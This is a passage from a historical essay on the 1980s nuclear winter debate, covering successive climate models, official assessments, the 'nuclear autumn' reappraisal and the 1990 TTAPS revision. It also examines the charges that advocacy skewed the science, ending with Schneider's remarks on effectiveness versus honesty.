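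Aleksandrov and Stenchikov's 1983 simulation used yearly average conditions. The simulated continents cooled by 20 to 40°C, reached their coldest point after 10 to 20 days, and took three to five months to recover halfway. Because of the error in the simulation's optical depth, these figures correspond to about 1,000 teragrams of smoke. The simulation was still useful for showing that the oceans would moderate the cold and that smoke could disrupt the tropical winds that control the rain belts. Turco, who had criticized the model's limitations, wrote that the calculations "deserved special recognition" as the first of their kind. Aleksandrov disappeared in March 1985 at a scientific meeting in Spain, and his colleagues never heard from him again.

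### Smoke that rises in sunlight

In the next models, the smoke could move. Thompson's 1985 simulation released 180 teragrams of smoke above the NATO and Warsaw Pact countries over two days, at heights up to 7 kilometers. After ten days, smoke covered almost everything north of 10 degrees north, but some places had at least ten times as much as others. Sunlight drove some of the smoke above 20 kilometers, and winds carried it as far as 30 degrees south. The land still cooled about as much as it had with a fixed smoke layer, but the simulation probably overstated the cooling because it did not include rain removing smoke from the air.

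Robert Malone and his colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory added rainout to their copy of the NCAR model and published the results in 1985 and 1986. In their main case, they released 170 teragrams of soot over seven days. To test the model, they also released the same mass of particles that absorbed no sunlight. Rain removed these at about the rate seen in the real atmosphere. After 15 to 20 days, few of these particles remained, most of them below 5 kilometers, while much of the soot was far above that height.

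The soot stayed aloft because it changed the atmosphere around it. In the model's July simulation, sunlight heated the smoky air about 15 kilometers above the Arctic by some 100°C, and the air near the equator by 60°C. This hot layer kept the air below from rising, so the top of the region with clouds and rain dropped by 5 to 7 kilometers, leaving most of the remaining soot above the rain. The model lost 40 percent of its smoke in the first six days, but by day 40 it was losing only about half a percent a day.

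Malone's group varied the season and the amount of smoke:

| Smoke released | Season | Share still in the air on day 40 | Time for the smoke to fall to 37%, at the day-40 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 teragrams | July | 7% | 17 days |
| 20 teragrams | July | 22% | 40 days |
| 60 teragrams | July | 35% | 105 days |
| 170 teragrams | July | 36% | 180 days |
| 500 teragrams | July | 28% | 217 days |
| 170 teragrams | January | 14% | 45 days |
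| 170 teragrams, released at 2 to 5 kilometers | January | 4% | 14 days |

Small amounts of smoke washed out quickly because they warmed the air too little to slow their removal. In January the northern sun was too weak to lift much smoke, and rain removed it several times faster than in July. Rain therefore offered little protection after a large war in summer, when the cold would do the most damage to crops.

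The two groups got similar temperature results. The table shows the average cooling of land in July. The Los Alamos figures cover the first two weeks and Thompson's cover days 10 to 15.

| Smoke released | Los Alamos, 30–60°N | Thompson, 30–60°N | Los Alamos, 0–30°N | Thompson, 0–30°N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 teragrams | 10°C | 14°C | 3°C | 4°C |
| 170–180 teragrams | 20°C | 23°C | 8°C | 12°C |
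| 500–540 teragrams | 30°C | 26°C | 16°C | 19°C |

These figures also count against Sagan's threshold of 100 teragrams. In the Los Alamos model, each tripling of the smoke added about 10°C of cooling at middle latitudes, with no sudden jump. A war that produced 60 teragrams, below the threshold, could still cool the land by 10°C or more in the middle of the growing season. If there is no threshold, it cannot serve as a target for arms cuts, and staying below 100 teragrams does not guarantee safety.

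### Why the estimates differed

The largest correction came from the oceans. Covey's group found that in their model, warm sea air flowed far inland above the surface, and turbulence mixed it down to the ground. Rainout made the Los Alamos temperatures about 20 to 25 percent milder than Thompson's. Neither group had yet included infrared absorption or the clumping of particles, which reduced the cooling further.

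Other omissions had the opposite effect. When Ramaswamy and Kiehl added a layer of dust above the smoke, the surface cooling grew from 32 to 40°C. A group at Oregon State University, Livermore and Stony Brook ran its own three-dimensional model with the same assumptions as Covey's, and the surface cooled by about 7°C more. The group suspected that the NCAR model mixed too much warm air downward, which had already worried Covey's group. At the Max Planck Institute, Crutzen and two colleagues found that sooty snow on frozen ground could double the time needed for a 90 percent recovery, from about 45 to 90 days, because even dirty snow reflects much more sunlight than bare land.

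Two errors in the NCAR model partly canceled each other out. To save computer time, the model replaced the daily cycle of sunlight with a constant average, which Teller said could seriously exaggerate the cold. Robert Cess of Stony Brook tested this for smoke with an absorption optical depth of 0.9. With constant sunlight, 41 watts per square meter reached the ground, compared with 55 under a realistic daily cycle and 250 under a clear sky. The model also ignored the scattering of sunlight by smoke, which offset about half of the first error.

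Better climate models could not determine how much smoke would enter the air. At a conference in February 1986, some researchers presented estimates of the fuel in cities that were as low as a third of earlier ones. Crutzen's group had estimated that there was less wood to burn than TTAPS had, but more oil, so its total for black carbon was nearly the same.

Turco argued that burning plastics would make a nuclear winter worse. He estimated that the industrialized countries had about 400 teragrams of plastics and synthetic fibers in use. For the year 2000, he calculated that plastic smoke alone could have an absorption optical depth of 0.1 to 1.2, averaged over the whole Earth, compared with 0.5 for the urban smoke in the TTAPS baseline. His calculation assumed that 1,000 to 2,000 teragrams of plastic would burn, but he projected that only about 800 would be in use by then, so the rest would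 have to come from dumps and landfills. With the 400 teragrams in use when he wrote, the same method gives about 0.04 to 0.24.

Muench and colleagues combined low, middle and high values for fuel, smoke and soot, and assumed that half the smoke would wash out early. Spread over half the Northern Hemisphere, the smoke had an optical depth of 0.2, 2 or 10, which would let through 82, 14 or 0.004 percent of direct sunlight. This range, from a hazy day to darkness, was a much larger source of uncertainty than the differences between the climate models.

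### The official assessments

The National Research Council's full report, *The Effects on the Atmosphere of a Major Nuclear Exchange*, came from a committee of 18 scientists under George Carrier of Harvard. Its main case assumed 180 teragrams of smoke, the amount Thompson later used, but the committee thought anything from 20 to 650 teragrams was plausible. At the low end, a summer war would cause a cool spell, and at the high end its effects would be worse than those in the TTAPS baseline. The committee worded its conclusions cautiously because the range was so wide.

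By March 1985, when the National Academy held a symposium on the subject, John Ahearne saw a consensus among researchers that "some version of nuclear winter would follow a nuclear attack," as he wrote in Resources. The researchers still disagreed about thresholds, duration and much of the atmospheric physics.

SCOPE chose what it called a "middle ground" between minimum and worst-case estimates. Its scientists expected sharp cooling under dense patches of smoke. They also expected thin smoke to reach the Southern Hemisphere within one or two weeks of a war in the northern spring or summer. Temperatures there would probably fall by no more than several degrees, since it would already be the cold season. Smoke that reached stable layers of the atmosphere could stay for a year or more and cool the whole globe by several degrees. This longer-term cooling received much less study than the effects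 in the first weeks, although a cool second summer could matter as much for food as a freeze in the first.

SCOPE's second volume shifted the emphasis from cold to hunger. Its *Introduction* says that few people would freeze to death and that nobody would die from a few weeks of dim light. Most indirect deaths would result from the loss of food. *Integration of Effects on Human Populations* (Harwell and Harwell, 1985) cites estimates that blast, heat and fallout would directly kill several hundred million people, mostly in the northern middle latitudes. A World Health Organization study put the number at 1.1 billion in a severe case with attacks on cities around the world.

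Harwell and Harwell concluded that modest cooling could ruin harvests. An average drop of 5 to 7°C over a growing season would severely limit or eliminate the yield of most crops, and some would suffer from a drop of 1 to 3°C. Rice can fail after a brief spell of nights at 10 to 15°C, depending on when the cold comes. Japan was their main example of a country losing food imports. Its own production and imports together could feed about one and a half times its population if people ate the grain normally fed to animals and cut their rations. Without imports, Japan could feed only about half its population.

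SCOPE's scientists concluded that "the majority of the world's population is at risk of starvation" after a large nuclear war, and that the risk would spread from the combatants to countries that depended on them for food and fuel. They added that even the atmospheric scientists' lower estimates of many effects could devastate agriculture. This was the strongest argument against treating milder temperatures as reassuring.

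The famine estimate depends on strong assumptions. Harwell and Harwell assumed that all food exports would stop. They also assumed that survivors within each country would share food perfectly and that no food would go to people who later starved, and these two assumptions make their results too optimistic. In the Bengal famine of 1943, by contrast, some 3 million people died after a loss of only about 10 percent of the rice. The Japanese calculation includes no change in the climate. Many of the deaths outside the warring countries would come from the collapse of trade, and would happen even if TTAPS had been entirely wrong about smoke.

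In March 1986 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, issued a 55-page report on nuclear winter and the uncertainties about the long-term effects of nuclear war.

Turco wrote that the theory now stood on "a much firmer scientific basis than ever before," and that the new temperature drops were very similar to those of 1983 once oceans and seasons were properly taken into account. The figures partly support this. The ocean correction in the TTAPS paper reduces a drop of 35°C to about 25°C inland and 10°C on the coasts, and the Los Alamos average of 20°C lies between them. But the models he cited left out several effects that reduce the cooling. The official reports were also not fully independent of each other. Muench and colleagues point out that the committees consulted many of the same experts, and Turco himself had worked on both the National Research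 Council and SCOPE reports.

### "Nuclear Winter Reappraised"

In the summer of 1986, *Foreign Affairs*, which had carried Sagan's case for arms cuts, published a much milder forecast by two NCAR scientists. *Nuclear winter reappraised* (Thompson and Schneider, 1986) reported simulations that included rainout, clumping of particles, scattering of sunlight, infrared absorption and dust. Both scientists had worked on the earlier NCAR models and defended them against Singer, so they were hard to dismiss as habitual opponents of the theory.

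Their main graph showed the average land temperature between 30 and 50 degrees north after a one-day war in July. They considered smoke releases of 60 and 180 teragrams. For a given amount of smoke, the land cooled much less than in earlier studies. Infrared absorption alone warmed the surface by about 6°C, and the clumping and removal of particles warmed it further. In 1985 Thompson had calculated a cooling of 23°C for 180 teragrams. Subtracting 6°C leaves about 17°C, before accounting for clumping and removal. Between 10 and 30 degrees north, the cooling in the 60-teragram case was about 3.5°C.

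Muench's Air Force group drew on the newer models to estimate average July cooling for land between 30 and 60 degrees north. With 30 teragrams of smoke, the estimate was 7°C during the first week and 2°C a month after the war. With 110 teragrams, it reached 13°C and was still 10°C after a month. Local temperatures could differ from these averages by up to 9°C in either direction. The group judged the averages to be a third to a sixth of some early estimates for continents.

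Thompson and Schneider directly contradicted Sagan's argument on two points. They wrote that the apocalyptic global conclusions of the original hypothesis now had a "vanishingly low level of probability," and they saw no real prospect of human extinction. They also rejected the idea of a sharp threshold for catastrophe, because the cooling would vary widely from place to place and depend heavily on which targets were hit.

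The models of the previous two years supported Thompson and Schneider on the threshold. The expected cooling of only a few degrees in the Southern Hemisphere also supported them on extinction. But "vanishingly low" was a strong claim to base on simulations that covered roughly the first month of a war and started with 60 or 180 teragrams of smoke, when the National Research Council had considered 650 plausible. The evidence justified treating extinction as very unlikely, but it did not show precisely how unlikely.

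Sagan objected in the journal's next issue. He called the graph misleading because it showed the TTAPS curve without the ocean correction given in the text of the 1983 paper. He also thought the NCAR group had released its smoke too low and removed too much of it early. Thompson and Schneider replied that even a corrected curve would leave a large difference. Sagan had publicized the uncorrected temperatures himself, which weakened his complaint about the graph. His point about height was serious because the results depended on it. But it did not clearly favor him, since all but the most intense fires leave most of their smoke in the lower atmosphere.

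Turco accepted the new temperatures for the sake of argument. He answered that summer cooling of only 5 to 10°C would still cause severe agricultural problems.

The MIT scholars George Rathjens and Ronald Siegel called the NCAR work the most impressive modeling they had seen and thought 60 teragrams might be the most reasonable estimate of the smoke. They wrote that even "nuclear fall" might be too strong a name for the result, and that the whole subject was a diversion from the much larger direct effects of a war. The name "nuclear autumn" became shorthand for the milder forecast, and many people took it to mean that the theory had failed.

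Thompson and Schneider rejected that reading. They warned Rathjens and Siegel against treating a cooling of 3.5°C in the subtropics as harmless, because the model was uncertain and a disrupted monsoon could cause mass starvation. They agreed with Sagan and Turco that effects after the first 30 days, such as early fall frosts, could be important. They were willing to keep the name "nuclear winter" if it covered darkness, fallout and air pollution as well as cold, all of them "generally inimical to many forms of life." Their article refuted Sagan's claims about extinction and a threshold, but it did not rule out a worldwide famine.

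### The TTAPS team's revision in 1990

In January 1990, Turco, Toon, Ackerman, Pollack and Sagan published *Climate and Smoke* in *Science*, a review of the research since their first paper. They now estimated that the most likely amount of soot from a full-scale war would cool land at northern middle latitudes by an average of 10 to 20°C in midsummer. They still expected local drops of up to 35°C and summer frosts, but only in some regions.

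The table compares large wars that differ in smoke and season, so it shows how the estimates changed overall, not the effect of any single improvement. The third column contains the higher of the two Air Force estimates.

| | TTAPS, 1983 | Los Alamos, 1986 | Muench and colleagues, from models up to 1986 | TTAPS, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke | 225 teragrams | 170 teragrams | 110 teragrams | "Most likely" amount for a full-scale war |
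| Season | Yearly average | July | July | Midsummer |
| Average cooling of northern land | About 35°C, or 25°C inland with the ocean correction | 20°C | 13°C | 10 to 20°C |
| Local extremes | Not calculated | More than 15°C over most of Asia and North America | Up to about 22°C | Up to 35°C |
| Duration | Below freezing for several months | 36% of the smoke still in the air on day 40 | 10°C below normal after a month | Soot lasts longer than in a normal atmosphere |

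The middle of the 1990 range is a drop of 15°C, less than half the uncorrected 1983 figure and about 60 percent of the corrected one. The team nevertheless presented its review as a confirmation of the basic physics. This is fair for the darkening and cooling, which every model reproduced, and for the long life of the smoke, a finding the newer models had strengthened. It is much less fair for the forecast that had made the theory famous, that the continents would stay frozen for months even after a summer war.

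The review also included two dangers that had played little part in the first paper's temperature forecast. Smoke could disrupt the monsoon rains, and soot that heated the stratosphere could destroy much of the northern ozone layer, even in a war with few of the very large bombs that had caused worry about ozone in the 1970s. Both would threaten people in places where the temperature hardly changed. Elsewhere, even the low end of the new range exceeded the 5 to 7°C of cooling that could eliminate most grain harvests if it lasted through the growing season.

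## The charge that advocacy shaped the science, 1984 to 1990

As the forecasts grew milder, critics asked why the first one had been so severe, and several blamed the authors' wish for disarmament. They tended to combine three separate claims, that Sagan and his colleagues had released their results improperly, that they had made technical choices that favored the worst case, and that the results were false. Each claim can be true without the others. For example, scientists can announce a correct result too early, or get a wrong answer without having any political aims because their model leaves out the oceans.

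The publicity started before publication, and Sagan overstated how far scientists agreed. Later models predicted much less cooling but confirmed that so much smoke would darken and chill the land. It is harder to say whether politics influenced the numbers, and that accusation would most damage the authors' reputations as scientists.

### The accusers

In *Towards a scientific exercise*, published in *Nature* in January 1986, the MIT meteorologist Kerry Emanuel wrote that nuclear winter research had "become notorious for its lack of scientific integrity." He traced the problem to scientists' sense of responsibility for the atomic bomb, which he thought had at times tainted their objectivity. He complained that researchers had failed to quantify the large uncertainties about fires and smoke, that their global climate models were highly approximate, and that their results had appeared in the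 popular press before peer review.

Only the complaint about the popular press directly concerns advocacy. The other two describe ordinary weaknesses of a young field, and the National Research Council had already published a range of 20 to 650 teragrams for the smoke. Emanuel thought matters were improving. His commentary introduced the British simulation of a patch of smoke, which he welcomed as a step away from "political advocacy."

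A newspaper columnist repeated the complaint about peer review that February. A letter of reply, printed in The Christian Science Monitor as *Scientists on nuclear winter*, pointed out that scientists, including researchers from the American weapons laboratories, had reviewed the SCOPE report at length at a workshop in 1985. This is a good defense of SCOPE, but it does not answer a complaint about how Sagan released the TTAPS results in 1983.

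George Rathjens was the hardest critic to dismiss as a defender of nuclear arsenals. He chaired the Council for a Livable World, an arms control organization, and Sagan, in his *Foreign Affairs* essay, had thanked him for discussing or reviewing it. Rathjens called nuclear winter "the worst example of the misrepresentation of science to the public in my memory." He was criticizing how the authors presented the science, and did not say in that remark whether they had rigged the calculation.

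Russell Seitz made all three charges together, first in the fall 1986 issue of *The National Interest*, a conservative foreign policy journal, and then in *The Wall Street Journal*. He claimed that peace activists wanted a new horror to dramatize nuclear war and that a group of scientists supplied one. He called the TTAPS study "worst-case analysis run amok." In the newspaper version, he wrote that the team had leaned toward the worst case for dozens of numbers and that political considerations had "subliminally skewed the model." He did not list those numbers, and nobody can check a subliminal influence.

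Seitz declared the theory dead and blamed a "notorious lack of scientific integrity." The phrase came from a commentary in *Nature* signed by Emanuel, but Seitz told his readers that it was the judgment of *Nature* itself. Seitz also confused the researchers' conduct with the truth of their results. The forecast had become milder because modelers had added winds, oceans and infrared absorption, and they would have found the same thing even if Sagan had not hired a publicist.

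Many of Seitz's technical criticisms were accurate. The TTAPS model had no geography and no nights, only constant sunlight at a third of its normal strength, and its smoke appeared all at once as an even layer. He was less careful about probability. He compared the study to a chain of 40 coin tosses that all had to come up heads, and said that the odds approached those of being dealt a royal flush. The chance of 40 heads is

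$$2^{-40} \approx 9\times10^{-13},$$

or about one in a trillion, whereas the chance of a royal flush is about one in 650,000. The more important mistake is that most steps in the calculation have no heads or tails. The burned area, the fuel and the share of fuel that becomes smoke are quantities, and the true value of each may be higher or lower than the chosen one. If one of them is too high, the war produces less smoke, but the theory does not collapse.

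Seitz could have made a better argument from the same facts, because modest biases that go unnoticed in individual numbers can multiply into a large error. The mass of smoke is the product of area, fuel and smoke fraction. If TTAPS had set each of these only 50 percent too high, the total would have been $1.5^3 \approx 3.4$ times too high, and the 137 teragrams of urban smoke in the baseline war should have been about 41.

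Seitz cited newer climate models as evidence that the results were false. He reported that Stephen Schneider of NCAR now expected July temperatures above 50 degrees Fahrenheit in the middle of America after a severe war, and he joked that this was hard to tell from the coolest days of summer. But 50°F is 10°C, about 13°C colder than an ordinary July in Iowa, which averages about 23°C. SCOPE's biologists thought a drop roughly half that size would eliminate most grain harvests if it lasted through the growing season. Schneider objected in a letter to *The Wall Street Journal* three weeks later, and he and Thompson continued to deny that their milder forecast refuted the basic theory.

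### Did the technical choices lean toward disaster?

Brian Martin's 1988 study is the most systematic attempt to find out whether advocacy shaped the science. Martin corresponded with people on both sides and argued that the TTAPS and biologists' papers made a series of assumptions emphasizing the worst case. As a sociologist of science, he did not try to judge which results were correct. His evidence can therefore show where the authors had a choice and what they chose, but not how much a neutral choice would have changed the predicted temperatures.

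Martin first questioned the choice of war scenarios. TTAPS gave no detailed strategic reason for any of them, and he remarked that a cynic might think the team had chosen them because they produced enough smoke or dust. The yields in the study ranged from 100 to 10,000 megatons, but the amount of soot varied much less. Scenarios with a wider range of soot would have made the results seem to depend much more on what the weapons hit.

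The 100-megaton war is the best example. It assumed that every bomb hit a city center and that each square kilometer of inner city produced three to five times as much smoke as in the baseline war. Without both assumptions, the team could not have reported that less than 1 percent of the world's arsenals might be enough to cause a nuclear winter. The counterforce case is evidence against the charge. Sagan called it "highly conservative" because it assumed that 3,000 megatons would start no fires. The team had also cut the share of the baseline yield that fell on cities from half in its draft to a fifth. Authors who wanted as much smoke as possible would have had little reason to make either choice.

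Martin's criticism of the biologists is more damaging. Paul Ehrlich and his co-authors took the TTAPS temperatures for land and applied them to the whole globe, although more than two-thirds of it is sea. If all the land on Earth cooled by 35°C and the air over the sea by 3°C, the average would be

$$0.29 \times 35 + 0.71 \times 3 \approx 12\,^\circ\text{C},$$

about a third of the land figure. Even this assumes that the southern continents would cool as much as the northern ones. The mistake matters most for islands, coasts and the Southern Hemisphere, where the survivors would be.

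The biologists also gave no argument for human extinction in the body of their paper. Seitz found a related problem in Sagan's *Foreign Affairs* article, which cited the paper while it was still in press. Sagan quoted the biologists as expecting extinctions on the scale of the dinosaurs' in "almost any realistic case" of war between the superpowers. According to Seitz, this passage failed peer review, and the published paper does not contain it. If he is right, policymakers read a claim that the reviewers had rejected.

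Not all of the TTAPS authors supported the claim about extinction. In January 1990 Turco told *The New York Times* that he had never believed nuclear winter alone could wipe out humanity, and called the idea "a speculation of others, including Carl Sagan." He still expected the end of civilization as people knew it. Seitz reproduces the interview on his website, in *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016). Turco's statement would have been more useful in 1983, when millions of *Parade* readers had only Sagan's version.

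The first evidence against the charge is in TTAPS itself, which admitted in its abstract that the results were imprecise, included a correction for the oceans, and separated "nominal" cases from "severe" ones. Replications by other groups confirm the physics, but most borrowed the TTAPS smoke estimates, so they cannot show whether TTAPS had skewed those estimates. Martin asked for an open discussion of what it would mean for policy if researchers were defending the theory by confirming it instead of trying to refute it.

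The comparison with SCOPE is more informative for the smoke itself. SCOPE deliberately chose a mid-range estimate of about 30 teragrams of soot, close to the 27 or so in the TTAPS baseline. Turco worked on both studies, so the agreement is not fully independent, but it is hard to reconcile with Seitz's claim that the TTAPS team had pushed dozens of numbers toward the worst case. *Time* reported in 1983 that Teller's colleagues at Livermore thought Sagan and Ehrlich might be overstating the effects by a factor of two or three. An error of that size would be serious, but honest researchers could easily make it when the published figures varied so much. *Uncertainties in the smoke source term for 'nuclear winter' studies* (1986), a paper in *Nature* by Joyce Penner of Livermore, concluded that the published values for each factor allowed either comparatively minor or massive effects on the climate.

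The dispute continued in 1990, when Turco assumed that a full-scale war would burn 5,075 teragrams of material. Richard Small of the Pacific-Sierra Research Corporation, who used blueprints and records of real buildings, estimated that at most 1,475 teragrams would burn in the United States, even if every Soviet weapon exploded and everything flammable caught fire. He expected less to burn in Europe and less in the Soviet Union, so his total for the three regions would be under 4,425 teragrams, still below Turco's estimate. This is some evidence that the TTAPS team still preferred high fuel estimates, though Turco said he had drawn on the estimates of several groups.

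Evidence of a political motive cannot settle whether advocacy shaped the science. Spencer Weart, a historian of climate research, writes in *The Discovery of Global Warming* that the scientists did the nuclear winter work "mainly for public consumption." *Nuclear Winter Hysterics*, a 1989 letter in The Scientist, went further and described even Crutzen and Birks's 1982 article as a study directed toward supporting the antinuclear movement. But Crutzen and Birks's result on ozone had weakened the movement's best-known argument.

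There is good evidence that advocacy influenced the 100-megaton case, the biologists' use of land temperatures, and what both papers put in their summaries. The evidence is weak for the physical inputs to the baseline war, which were mostly within the range that other specialists considered reasonable.

### The missing 30 percent

Sagan openly left the correction of some 30 percent out of most of his *Foreign Affairs* essay "to provide a small margin of safety," a questionable choice that exaggerated how cold it would get. (His own example, a drop of 30°C instead of 40°C, is strictly a correction of 25 percent.) He also left out the possibility that soot would stay in the air longer than the team had calculated, which might prolong the worst of the cold beyond a year, so he may have understated how long the cold would last.

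Sagan included a margin of safety in his estimate, whereas engineers designing a bridge estimate the traffic as accurately as they can and then add a margin when deciding how strong to make it. A policymaker who read the later pages of the essay and added his own caution would have counted caution twice. Sagan had also written his summary of the science "particularly for the lay reader," who was the least able to correct for the margin.

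The correction does not change his main conclusion about food. It would reduce the cooling in the baseline war from about 35°C to about 25°C, still far more than the 12 to 15°C that he thought would end wheat and corn production in the United States.

The correction matters more for an attack on military targets alone. TTAPS found 5 to 10°C of cooling in that case, and the correction would reduce this to between 3.5 and 7°C, roughly a quarter to a half of the cooling Sagan said would end the harvest. He still wrote that a 3,000-megaton war was likely to wipe out American grain production, but to reach that conclusion he had to add social collapse and fires that the case explicitly excluded. He also compared even his mildest cases to an ice age, in which temperatures typically fall by about 10°C. With the correction, that comparison no longer holds for an attack on military targets alone.

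Sagan told this essay's readers what he was doing, so he cannot fairly be accused of hiding the correction from them, though *Parade*'s readers never heard of it. But the passage is direct evidence that he let the seriousness of the subject influence which number he used, so Seitz did not have to guess at anything subliminal in this case.

### Disputed quotations and credentials

Sagan had cited favorable comments from scientists to support the study, and Seitz responded by citing unfavorable ones. Martin wrote to five of the scientists Seitz had quoted and asked whether the quotations were accurate.

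| Scientist | Seitz's quotation | Reply to Martin |
|---|---|---|
| Freeman Dyson, Institute for Advanced Study | "an absolutely atrocious piece of science" | Did not believe he had said it, but could not prove it |
| Richard Feynman, California Institute of Technology | "I really don't think these guys know what they're talking about" | Could not remember whether it was exactly accurate |
| Jonathan Katz, Washington University | "Humbug," after a journalist warned him against four-letter words | Confirmed it |
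| Victor Weisskopf, MIT | "The science is terrible, but, perhaps the psychology is good" | Did not remember it, but may have called the science "unreliable" |
| Michael McElroy, Harvard | "They stacked the deck" | Did not answer |

Only Katz fully confirmed the words Seitz attributed to him. Dyson denied his quotation, but Martin found that Dyson's 1988 book, *Infinite in All Directions*, seemed to support Seitz's account of his views. Weisskopf told Martin that nuclear winter was unproven but "rather plausible." Seitz had made him sound more hostile than that, but the TTAPS authors also exaggerated when they told *The Wall Street Journal* that he forcefully denied the quotation.

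Martin notes that none of these scientists was an active researcher in the field. Their remarks show that some eminent physicists privately had a low opinion of the study, which matters because Sagan had claimed broad agreement, but they are poor evidence that the results were wrong. Only McElroy's remark alleges deliberate tilting, and it is the only one on which Martin got no reply.

The TTAPS team defended its peer review and pointed to studies that had confirmed its findings. It also attacked Seitz personally. In a letter that *The National Interest* did not print, Turco described him as a stock investment consultant "now dabbling in atmospheric physics" who had never been the principal author of a peer-reviewed scientific work. The team contrasted this with its own Leo Szilard Award from the American Physical Society.

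Martin found several errors in this description. Seitz had an appointment at Harvard and had been director of technology assessment at the investment firm. He had also been the principal author of peer-reviewed work, although Martin's only example is a short item of correspondence in *Nature* about smoke from a Siberian fire. Even someone with no publications could have been right that a public relations firm had promoted the theory, or that the supporting data remained unpublished. Martin observes that the team never discussed whether Seitz's political criticism might be partly true.

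Turco used the same defense in 1990, when he called Seitz and Rathjens "nonspecialists with political axes to grind." The description fits Rathjens badly, since he had worked for arms control for years and would have gained from a frightening result. Rathjens had put Small's latest smoke estimates into a standard model and calculated a cooling of about 9°C after a full-scale war in midsummer, just below the new TTAPS range of 10 to 20°C. By then the two sides were arguing more about the word "winter" than about the temperature. Schneider, who preferred "nuclear fall," said that the TTAPS team's numbers had "more or less converged with ours."

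### The critics' own commitments

Seitz, who favored American military strength against the Soviet Union, openly worried about the theory's effect on NATO, which relied on the threat to use nuclear weapons if it was losing a conventional war in Europe. If people believed that even a small nuclear war would destroy the climate, Soviet leaders might conclude that NATO would never carry out its threat. Seitz was therefore judging the theory partly by its effect on policy, as he accused Sagan of doing.

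Other critics also had earlier commitments. John Maddox, the editor of *Nature*, had attacked environmental alarm in a 1972 book called *The Doomsday Syndrome*. Teller wanted the United States to be able to fight a nuclear war, as a way of preventing one. Fred Singer had published calculations that cast doubt on the danger of supersonic airliners to the ozone layer. On the other side, Ehrlich had been predicting environmental disaster since *The Population Bomb*. Martin found that nearly all the participants who had been in earlier environmental disputes kept the same assumptions about how fragile nature is. He thought this neither surprising nor especially worrying. Singer is a good illustration because, whatever his motives, he had correctly seen that infrared absorption and the clumping of particles would make the cooling milder.

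Martin did see one important difference between the sides, which was that the critics mostly built no models of their own and concentrated on gaps in other people's. This is legitimate but easier, because anyone can find an omission in a climate model, while only a new calculation can show which way it changes the result. The largest revisions came from Thompson, Schneider and other modelers who took the theory seriously.

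The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway are much harsher on some of the critics. Their book *Merchants of Doubt* (2010) argues that a small group of physicists spread doubt about scientific findings that threatened policies the group supported. Three of them, Robert Jastrow, Frederick Seitz and William Nierenberg, founded the George C. Marshall Institute in 1984 to defend Reagan's missile defense program. They had an obvious reason to dislike the idea of nuclear winter, since Sagan argued that even a few percent of the Soviet missiles getting through could cause one. Jill Lepore argued in "The Atomic Origins of Climate Science" (*The New Yorker*, 2017) that skeptics of nuclear winter had created institutions that later challenged the science of global warming.

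This history explains some of the hostility to Sagan, but not the main scientific objections. The Livermore group had doubts about the smoke in August 1983, before the Marshall Institute existed. Emanuel, Rathjens, Thompson and Schneider do not fit the description of missile defense advocates. Russell Seitz's link to the institute is uncertain. bleu255's *1986 The National Interest fall issue with Russell Seitz*, a page on a personal website, describes him as Frederick Seitz's cousin and states that the institute partly funded his article, but it offers no document to support the funding claim.

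Defenders of the theory exaggerated too. The blog post *January 30, 2017 Issue* (2017) quotes Lepore describing the TTAPS paper as forecasting a winter that might end "all life on the planet." The paper did not predict this, and even the biologists had not claimed it.

Oreskes and Conway thought that the scientific process had basically worked. In a passage reproduced in LitCharts' *Frederick Seitz Quotes in Merchants of Doubt*, they write that scientists tested the hypothesis, narrowed the range of cooling, and reached a general consensus that a major war would cool the Earth for weeks to months and perhaps longer. This fairly summarizes what the climate models found for a given amount of smoke, but it overstates the agreement about how much smoke there would be, which Turco and Small still disputed in 1990.

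Institutions can also influence research by not pursuing a question. According to Martin, Teller mentioned that Livermore had studied the climatic effects of dust from nuclear explosions in the 1960s, but nobody issued a public warning or made the subject central to nuclear policy. The Arms Control Association's *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* argues that such incentives have shaped scientists' judgments of uncertainty throughout the debate. The Livermore study of 1983 is a partial exception, since a weapons laboratory broadly agreed with Sagan. The Pentagon's spending may be another. An account published by the Independent Institute, a free-market think tank, complains that the Defense Department paid millions of dollars for reports that accepted the theory "rather uncritically." If that is true, the researchers were not telling their sponsor what it wanted to hear.

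### Showing that a disaster is possible, or estimating what is likely

Martin traced much of the quarrel to different ideas of what the researchers had to prove. TTAPS and the biologists wanted to show that the worst might happen. Critics such as Rathjens and Ronald Siegel wanted to know what would probably happen, and expected anyone who predicted a nuclear winter to demonstrate it with high certainty.

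To show that a war could freeze the continents, a researcher needs only one plausible set of values for fuel, smoke and rain that leads to freezing. A critic can refute this only by showing that no plausible set does. Estimating what is likely instead requires judging how probable each value is, and in the 1980s there was hardly any data for such judgments. Because so much was unknown, SCOPE accepted worst-case, risk and "most probable" analyses as relevant methods.

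The National Research Council's range for the smoke allowed for effects from a cool spell to something worse than the TTAPS baseline. A scientist who said that a war might be catastrophic for the climate and one who expected a nuclear autumn could therefore both have been right.

An unlikely disaster can matter more to a decision than a likely inconvenience. If a war had a 10 percent chance of causing a famine that killed a billion people, the expected number of famine deaths would be 100 million, and a government that planned only for the most likely outcome would ignore all of them. But if the chance were one in a million, the expected number would be 1,000, far fewer than the blasts would kill. The word "could" covers both cases, and neither Sagan nor the biologists gave a probability of extinction. Even a rough figure would have given the critics something definite to dispute.

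High stakes do not settle who should carry the burden of proof, because the alternatives may be dangerous too. Sagan assumed leaders and machines could not be trusted with doomsday weapons forever, so he wanted defenders of large arsenals to prove that those arsenals were safe. Supporters of existing policy assumed leaders would remain as responsible as they had been since 1945, and could ask Sagan to prove that deep cuts would not make war more likely. Martin questioned whether the size of the climatic effect should matter so much, since blast, heat and fallout were already reason enough to make every effort to avoid a nuclear war.

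Some scientists hoped that official approval would end the argument. In a 1989 letter to The Scientist, Thomas Malone wrote that the United Nations had closed the "ideologic debate" in 1988 by accepting without dissent a report on the climatic effects of nuclear war. No government had been willing to object in public, but the vote could not settle how much smoke a burning city would produce or whether Sagan had been right to speak as he did.

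### Schneider on being effective and being honest

Schneider, who had both researched nuclear winter and publicly advocated action on global warming, discussed the conflict between science and advocacy in an October 1989 interview with *Discover* magazine. He said that as scientists, he and his colleagues had to tell the whole truth, with all the doubts and caveats. But as human beings they also wanted to reduce the risk of disastrous climate change, which required public support and therefore a great deal of media coverage. "So we have to offer up scary scenarios," he said, and "make little mention of any doubts we might have." He called this a "double ethical bind" that no formula could resolve. Each scientist, he said, had to decide on "the right balance" between "being effective and being honest," and he added, "I hope that means being both."

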